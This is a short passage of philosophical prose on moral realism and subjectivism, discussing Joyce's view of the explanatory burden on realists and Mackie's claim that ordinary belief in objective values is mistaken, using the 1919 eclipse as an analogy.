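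A better explanation of the evidence could also outweigh such a presumption. Newton's physics may be more intuitive than Einstein's, but Einstein's was much better at explaining what astronomers saw during the 1919 solar eclipse. Joyce thinks moral theories must also explain the evidence, and that this burden is heavier for realists than for subjectivists on the questions Mackie raised.

Mackie believed that ordinary people assume objective values, and he concluded that they were wrong. If ordinary people all turned out to be subjectivists, a realist could say that they were wrong too, since values that don't depend on what anyone thinks could exist even if nobody believed in them.
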